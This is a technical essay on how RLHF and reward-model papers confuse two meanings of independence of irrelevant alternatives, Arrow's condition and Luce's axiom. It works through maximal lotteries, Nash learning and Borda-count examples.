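In other words, if we draw one option from each lottery and put the two to a vote, *p* does not lose on average. Germain Kreweras considered such lotteries in 1965, and Peter Fishburn studied them in detail in 1984. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (2015) notes that other researchers have since rediscovered them several times, and that linear programming finds them efficiently. At least one such lottery always exists, by John von Neumann's theorem on two-player games in which one player's gain is the other's loss.

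If one option beats every other by majority, the maximal lottery picks it with certainty. In Profile 1 that option is blue, which beats red and green by three votes to two. If three options form a cycle, each gets a probability proportional to the margin between the *other two*.

Nash learning from human feedback looks for the same lottery by training. The developer searches for the policy that has the highest chance of producing the preferred response when facing its strongest rival. When two copies of that policy play each other, neither can gain by changing, so they form a Nash equilibrium. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) and Maura-Rivero and colleagues both identify this policy with the maximal lottery. That result assumes that indifferent people choose at random and that the developer sets no penalty for moving away from the original model.

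In Munos and colleagues' Nash-MD algorithm, the model being tuned generates one response, and a mixture of its current and original versions generates the other. The preference model compares the two, and the result is used as the reward.

They illustrate how Nash learning differs from RLHF with three types of people, each of whom cares about only one pair of responses. Type 1 prefers the second response to the first, type 2 the first to the third, and type 3 the third to the second. If the types make up 32, 34 and 34 per cent of the population, an RLHF policy without a penalty always gives the first response. If the shares shift to 34, 33 and 33 per cent, it always gives the second. Nash learning gives the three responses with probabilities 0.34, 0.34 and 0.32 in the first case, and 0.33, 0.33 and 0.34 in the second.

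The equilibrium can also jump when preferences change only slightly. Suppose 60 per cent of people prefer blue to red and 80 per cent prefer red to green. If 50.1 per cent prefer blue to green, the maximal lottery always picks blue. If 50.1 per cent prefer green to blue instead, the preferences form a cycle, and green's probability jumps from zero to about 25 per cent. Halpern and colleagues describe a similar sensitivity to near-duplicates. Adding an exact copy of a response does not change the other responses' probabilities, but adding a slightly different copy can.

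### The theorem of Brandl and Brandt

Brandl and Brandt (*Econometrica*, 2020) show how maximal lotteries relate to Arrow's theorem. In their model, both people and the group compare lotteries, and a pure option is a lottery that gives one option probability one. The group's preferences must be continuous, so that tiny changes in a lottery do not reverse a strict preference. If two lotteries are both better than a third, mixing them must also produce a lottery better than the third. The preferences must also satisfy a technical symmetry condition, but they need not be transitive.

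They define independence for sets of pure options:

> If everybody's preferences between lotteries over the options in *X* are the same in two profiles, the group's preferences between those lotteries must also be the same.

They prove that, with at least five options and a sufficiently varied set of possible preferences, only one rule satisfies this condition, respects unanimity and treats all people equally. Under this rule, the group prefers one lottery to another if a person chosen at random is more likely to prefer an option drawn from the first to one drawn from the second than the reverse. A lottery is maximal if the group prefers no other lottery to it. Individuals must also compare lotteries by which is more likely to give the option they prefer, so the rule ignores how strongly people prefer one option to another.

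The rule is consistent with Arrow's theorem because it violates the theorem's premise that the group's preferences form an ordering. The group's preferences between pure options match the majority's, so they can be cyclic. Even one person with a fixed ranking of four options can have cyclic preferences between lotteries, as in the earlier example of three responses with uncertain scores.

Brandl and Brandt argue that a group does not need transitive preferences when it may choose any mixture of the options. Transitivity normally guarantees that some option is best, but here the continuity and mixing conditions guarantee it. In their example, 100 delegates divide a budget among four proposals, and the majority preferences among the first three form a cycle. The best mixture gives the proposals weights of 1/6, 1/6, 2/3 and 0. Withdrawing the fourth proposal does not change the best mixture,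 because that proposal's weight was already 0.

The case for a lottery is less clear with a chatbot. Each user receives one answer, which can't be split the way a budget can, and when majority preferences form a cycle, a majority would have preferred some other answer to whichever one the lottery picks.

### Changing only opinions of green

If some of the three voters who rank blue, red, green in Profile 1 switch to green, blue, red, they still prefer blue to red. Blue therefore beats red three to two however many of them switch.

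| Voters who switch | Red | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| One | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Two | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Three | 0 | 1 | 0 |

After one switch, blue beats red by a margin of one, red beats green by three and green beats blue by one. Each option's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. Those margins are 1 for red, 1 for green and 3 for blue, so the probabilities are 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. This lottery's expected margin against blue is 0.2 × (−1) + 0.2 × 1 = 0. It is also zero against red and against green, so no other lottery beats it.

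Some change in these probabilities is reasonable, since blue should become less likely if people come to like green more. But after two switches the model would output red three times as often as blue, even though a majority still prefers blue to red and nobody has changed their preference between them.

None of this contradicts the theorem. In every row of the table, the group prefers blue to red, and between two lotteries over only those colours, it prefers the one with the higher probability of blue. The theorem's condition covers only these comparisons, so it doesn't apply to the lotteries that change, which all involve green. The results for each kind of independence follow.

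| What should not depend on opinions of green, or on its presence | Maximal lotteries |
|---|---|
| The group's preference between two lotteries over red and blue | Independent |
| The lottery chosen when only red and blue are on the menu | Independent |
| The odds of red over blue when all three are on the menu | Dependent |
| The odds of red over blue when green joins the menu (Luce's axiom) | Dependent |

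The second row is Arrow's original condition for choices, which is easy to satisfy. A Borda count recomputed for each menu satisfies it too, as Brandl and Brandt point out, and so does an unrestricted reward model retrained without green. Unlike Borda counts, maximal lotteries can also provide a single collective preference that both determines the choice from every menu and satisfies the first row.

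The last row fails because red's probability is 0 against blue alone but 0.2 when green is also available after one switch. This violates both regularity and Luce's axiom.

A still stronger condition would require the group's preference between *any* two lotteries to depend only on how each person compares those two. Brandl and Brandt note that their rule violates it. One example is the choice between blue for certain and a lottery that gives red 60 per cent of the time and green 40 per cent. The two voters who rank red first prefer the lottery, and the other three prefer blue whether or not they have switched. Yet the group prefers blue when nobody has switched and the lottery when two voters have, because switching reduces a voter's advantage for blue from 1 to 0.2.

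### The claim for maximal lotteries

Maura-Rivero and colleagues claim that maximal-lottery methods satisfy "the IIA property". Their main definition covers rules that return a single winner from a fixed menu. If each person ranks *a* and *b* the same way in two profiles, changing their other preferences must not affect whether the rule selects *a* or *b*. If we apply this condition to the probabilities in a lottery, the table of switching voters is a counterexample, because blue goes from certain to less likely than red.

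Their colour experiment does not test that definition, because it changed the menu and not anyone's opinions. Blue also beats both other colours in that profile, so any method that picks such a winner would pass. They also trained a model on a three-voter cycle, and it chose each colour about a third of the time. If they had removed green from that cycle, the maximal lottery would have put all its probability on one of the two remaining colours.

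An appendix to their paper gives Brandl and Brandt's definition, under which the claim is correct. But the appendix then describes the maximal lottery as the first in a ranking of lotteries, and the theorem does not provide such a ranking. The rule avoids Arrow's conclusion by giving up that ranking.

Developers who use Nash learning normally keep a penalty for moving away from the original model, so the result is no longer a maximal lottery. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) identifies the unique solution as a *quantal response equilibrium*. Each response's probability is its original probability multiplied by exp(*w*/*τ*), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one, where *w* is how often the response beats the policy's own answers and *τ* is the strength of the penalty. Those answers include green, so opinions of green affect the odds of red over blue even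 without a cycle.

In Profile 1, with three colours that start out equally probable, a weak penalty (*τ* = 0.1) gives blue 64 per cent of the answers and red 31 per cent. When *τ* is above about 0.43, red is more common than blue, which matches their order in the Borda count.

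## Which claims about reward models go wrong when the two are confused?

Xu and colleagues say that the preference estimates used in RLHF satisfy IIA, and they fault current algorithms for assuming it. Maura-Rivero and colleagues say that RLHF violates IIA, and they want a method that satisfies it. The two groups disagree about the facts and the remedy only if they mean the same condition by IIA. Xu and colleagues mean Luce's axiom, which they consider false of people, while Maura-Rivero and colleagues mean Arrow's condition. A developer could follow both recommendations by using maximal lotteries, which violate Luce's axiom but satisfy Brandl and Brandt's version of Arrow's condition.

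### Opposite verdicts on RLHF

Maura-Rivero and colleagues trace the apparent contradiction to two definitions of IIA in an appendix, where they refer readers to Ray's 1973 note. But their summary of Xu and colleagues' paper, that it shows RLHF satisfies IIA, is too broad. Xu and colleagues claim only that the model's estimates satisfy IIA, and they say that people's actual preferences for text do not.

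The appendix also misstates the example in which "dog", "cat" and "feline" are guesses at a person's favourite pet. Luce's axiom concerns the odds of "dog" over "cat" with and without "feline" as an option. When "feline" is available, the appendix's equation instead uses the odds of "dog" over "cat" and "feline" combined. The table compares these two odds for people who follow Luce's formula with equal weights, and for a population in which half love dogs, half love cats, and cat lovers pick at random between "cat" and "feline".

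| Odds | Luce's formula | Dog lovers and cat lovers |
|---|---|---|
| "Dog" over "cat", without "feline" | 1 to 1 | 1 to 1 |
| "Dog" over "cat", with "feline" | 1 to 1 | 2 to 1 |
| "Dog" over "cat" and "feline" together | 1 to 2 | 1 to 1 |

Luce's axiom requires the top two rows to match, which happens only with Luce's formula. The appendix's equation requires the top and bottom rows to match, which happens only with the dog and cat lovers. Both requirements can't be met if anybody picks "feline". The equation therefore describes how Xu and colleagues think people really choose, which Luce's axiom rules out. Maura-Rivero and colleagues then state the axiom correctly, but introduce it as a more formal version of the same idea.

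The same mistake affects the next remark, which connects the property to *composition consistency*, a condition that maximal lotteries satisfy. Composition consistency requires, among other things, that options every voter ranks next to each other share the probability that one of them would get alone. This requirement resembles the equation about pets rather than Luce's axiom.

Elsewhere in the appendix they call *clone-consistency* "a subcase of IIA". Clone-consistency requires that adding a near-copy of an option not change which option wins. It is a special case of the requirement that adding a losing option never changes the winner, but not of their formal definition of IIA, which compares two profiles on a single menu.

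Their main text confuses menus with profiles in the same way, because it says in words that the relative ranking of two options should not depend on whether a third is present.

The difference affects how we judge RLHF, because a developer can train a single reward model for all menus or a separate one for each. In one example profile, two voters rank the colours red, green, blue and three rank them blue, red, green. Arrow's original condition for choices requires the choice from a menu to depend only on how people rank the options on it.

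| | Odds of red over blue, without green | Odds of red over blue, with green | Luce's axiom | Arrow's original condition for choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model, trained on all three colours | 1.36 | 1.36 | Holds | Fails |
| A new model for each menu | 0.67 | 1.36 | Fails | Holds |

The single model fails Arrow's original condition because opinions of green helped determine the scores of red and blue, and those scores stay the same when green is unavailable. Retraining without green satisfies the condition because the new model uses no opinions of green, but then the odds depend on the menu. Both approaches fail the pairwise version of Arrow's condition, because opinions of green still affect the order of red and blue when all three colours are available.

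"RLHF satisfies IIA" and "RLHF violates IIA" can both be true, because the first can refer to Luce's axiom, which a single trained model's predictions satisfy, and the second to Arrow's pairwise condition, which the fitting procedure violates.

### Bradley–Terry and Arrow's premises

Someone who confuses the two conditions might argue that the Bradley–Terry model assumes IIA, that IIA is a premise of Arrow's theorem, and that reward-model training therefore meets that premise. This argument is hypothetical, but the wording of real papers makes the confusion easy. Xu and colleagues write that earlier work had formalised "this notion" and that another treatment suits their usage better, which could suggest that both treatments describe the same notion.

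The Bradley–Terry model is Luce's formula for pairs. It describes a single chooser, so we can't infer from it how a ranking fitted to several people's preferences will change when some of them change their minds.

Confusing the two conditions would lead a developer to look for the wrong fault. If the fitting procedure met Arrow's condition and turned every profile into a ranking, Arrow's theorem would imply that it sometimes overrides a unanimous preference or has a dictator. When annotators compare every pair equally often, an unrestricted fit does neither and violates Arrow's condition instead.

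*AI Alignment and Social Choice* applies Arrow's theorem to RLHF without making this mistake. It defines IIA as the requirement that people's preferences about a third option not affect the collective ranking of two others, and its argument is about voting rules in general. But it overstates the result by concluding that there is "no unique voting rule" for training AI democratically. Arrow's theorem rules out any rule that meets all the premises, but it doesn't determine how many acceptable rules remain once a developer relaxes one.

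The paper's other main argument depends on neither condition. It uses Amartya Sen's theorem that no procedure that handles every profile can both respect unanimous preferences and give at least two people the final say over a private matter of their own. In the paper's example, one annotator would rather have a chatbot stay neutral about a political party than call it fascist, and another would rather have it deny that the party is fascist than stay neutral. Sen's theorem does not assume independence, so correcting a mistake about IIA would not affect this argument.

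Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) also keep the two conditions separate in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*. They state Arrow's condition as a restriction on how the group compares two options. They say a rule for combining rankings must weaken the condition and let opinions about other options count if it is to avoid dictators, ruling groups and people with vetoes.

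### Scoring responses one at a time

The claim that other responses cannot affect how a reward model compares two responses is true only after training. The trained model scores each response separately, but comparisons with other responses helped determine those scores.

Conitzer and colleagues use an example to illustrate that three voting rules can produce three different rankings from the same votes. The same example shows how claims about reward models go wrong when Arrow's and Luce's conditions are confused.

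| Number of voters | 4 | 4 | 9 | 4 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | A | A | B | C | C |
| 2nd | B | C | C | A | B |
| 3rd | C | B | A | B | A |

Thirteen of the 23 voters prefer B to C. If annotators with these opinions compare every pair equally often, an unrestricted reward model ranks the responses by Borda count. The next table gives the Borda counts for these votes and for two changed versions in which every voter keeps the same preference between B and C.

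| Change | A | B | C | Which of B and C scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 24 | 25 | C |
| Two of the nine voters switch from B, C, A to B, A, C | 22 | 24 | 23 | B |
| A copy of C joins the comparisons | 28 | 37 | 36.5 | B |

When two voters start to prefer A to C, B overtakes C. This violates Arrow's condition, because the options are the same and only preferences between A and C have changed.

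Adding a copy of C has the same effect on the order, but it changes the set of responses without changing anyone's opinions. Thirteen voters prefer B to the copy, so B gains 13 points. C gains only 11.5 because voters split evenly between C and its copy. Arrow's condition does not directly cover this case, and both trained models still satisfy Luce's axiom.

Halpern and colleagues treat this as a separate problem. Exact copies can often be removed before training, but near-copies are harder to deal with. Under the requirement they describe, a response and its near-copy should get nearly the same reward, and adding the near-copy should barely change the rewards of unrelated responses.

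An and colleagues draw a distinction that helps explain why the inference is tempting. With only one pair, minimising the Bradley–Terry loss gives the higher score to the response the majority prefers. A reward model trained only on comparisons of B and C would score B higher by ln(13/10), or about 0.26. Trained on all three pairs, it scores C higher by about 0.06. An and colleagues call the one-pair result "local" and warn that it does not determine which voting rule the loss follows when there are many options.

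### Evidence about people's choices

Xu and colleagues claim that human preferences for text violate IIA. They don't conclude that this refutes Arrow's condition, though someone might read the claim that way.

Arrow's condition is a requirement on procedures, not a prediction about what anybody will choose. People argue for and against it on grounds of fairness, information and manipulation. The dog and cat lovers violate Luce's axiom as a group, but a majority vote on each pair of words still satisfies Arrow's condition, whatever these people would pick from a longer menu.

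Some findings about choice matter for Arrow's framework. An annotator whose preference between two answers changes when a third appears, as in the attraction effect, has no single ranking to submit. Someone must then decide which menu's preference to use. But this problem affects every rule that takes rankings as input, including rules that violate Arrow's condition, such as the Borda count.

The reverse inference also fails. Believing that a fair procedure should satisfy Arrow's condition does not in itself give a developer a reason to fit Luce's formula to people whose choices violate that formula.

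### Equivalence under mild conditions

The common reassurance that the versions of IIA are generally equivalent under mild conditions has a real result behind it. Suppose a rule picks one winner from every menu, using only the voters' rankings of the options on that menu, and removing a losing option never changes the winner. We can then build a collective ranking by electing a winner, removing it and repeating the election with the remaining options.

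If this process places *a* above *b*, then *b* was among the losers when *a* won. Removing the other losers does not change the winner, so *a* would also win a contest between *a* and *b* alone. The result of that contest depends only on how people rank *a* and *b* relative to each other, so the collective ranking satisfies Arrow's condition.

The assumptions are strong for reward models. A trained model's choice from a short menu depends on comparisons with responses outside that menu. Annotators as a group, and tuned language models, have choice probabilities instead of one fixed winner per menu. With probabilities, even a simple rule such as random dictatorship can satisfy Arrow's condition but violate Luce's. If there are at least three options and a rule meets all the assumptions, handles every preference profile and respects unanimity, Arrow's theorem implies that it is a dictatorship.

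In *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, Dai and Fleisig (2024) also urge caution about carrying conditions from one setting to another. Because a reward model must also score responses that nobody has compared, they want axioms that apply to scores and that distinguish the responses and annotators in the training data from all others. The three axioms they restate this way do not include Arrow's condition or Luce's axiom.

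One of Dai and Fleisig's translations changes a condition but keeps its name. A *Condorcet-consistent* voting rule elects any option that beats every other by majority. In their version, one response must outscore another by a given margin whenever people's average reward for it is higher by that margin. They say that the average captures the idea of majority preference, but the average and the majority can disagree. If two people value *a* at 1 more than *b*, and a third values *b* at 5 more than *a*, the majority prefers *a* but *b* has the higher average reward.

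"PMC" (pairwise majority consistency) has a similar problem. Hollender and Kraiczy use it for the requirement that the scores reproduce the whole majority ranking when there is one. An and colleagues use it for the requirement that a rule select the option that beats every other by majority, if there is one. The second requirement also applies when the remaining options form a cycle, but it does not restrict how the rule orders those remaining options.

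### Four questions for any claim about IIA

Four questions are usually enough to identify the condition behind a claim.

| Question | Luce's axiom | Arrow's condition |
|---|---|---|
| What varies? | The menu | The profile |
| What stays fixed? | The chooser | The menu, and how each person compares the two options |
| Is the output a probability or a ranking? | Choice probabilities | A collective ranking |
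| Which stage is it about? | Annotators' choices, or a trained model's predictions | The procedure that fits scores to comparisons |

If only the training data change, for example because developers collect more comparisons of one pair, a different result does not by itself violate either condition. Authors can state which stage they mean, as Hollender and Kraiczy do when they treat minimising the loss as the voting rule and the reward function as its output.

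We can apply these questions to a table caption in which An and colleagues write that "Borda-like scoring" violates "IIA/LIIA". The table lists training losses, and they treat each loss as a voting rule, so the claim concerns fitting, and the output is a ranking. "IIA" must then mean Arrow's condition, where people's opinions vary and the menu is fixed. The claim is true in that sense, as the example of the two voters who changed their minds about A showed. If "IIA" meant Luce's axiom, the claim would be false of a trained reward model, because its predicted odds do not depend on the menu.

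"LIIA" usually stands for *local* independence of irrelevant alternatives. It requires that options next to each other in the collective ranking keep their order when all the others are deleted. Here the menu varies and the profile stays fixed. The Borda count violates this condition too. In the colour profile it ranks red first, blue second and green last, but deleting green puts blue above red.

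The same caption also lists the Kemeny rule as violating "IIA/LIIA". The rule violates Arrow's condition (IIA), but in its ordinary form it satisfies the local one (LIIA). If another order of some neighbouring options agreed with more of the individual comparisons, switching to it would improve the whole ranking, because those options would keep their positions relative to all the others. This argument can fail for a reward function of limited form, which may be unable to produce the better order.

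*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* repeats the "IIA/LIIA" column and marks more methods as failing it. One is the Pluralistic Alignment Framework, which fits rewards to individual users or groups. The review lists the framework's other properties as dependent on the type of user, but marks IIA/LIIA as failed. Neither Arrow's condition nor local IIA can be tested on such a method until someone specifies how the separate rewards combine into a collective ranking.
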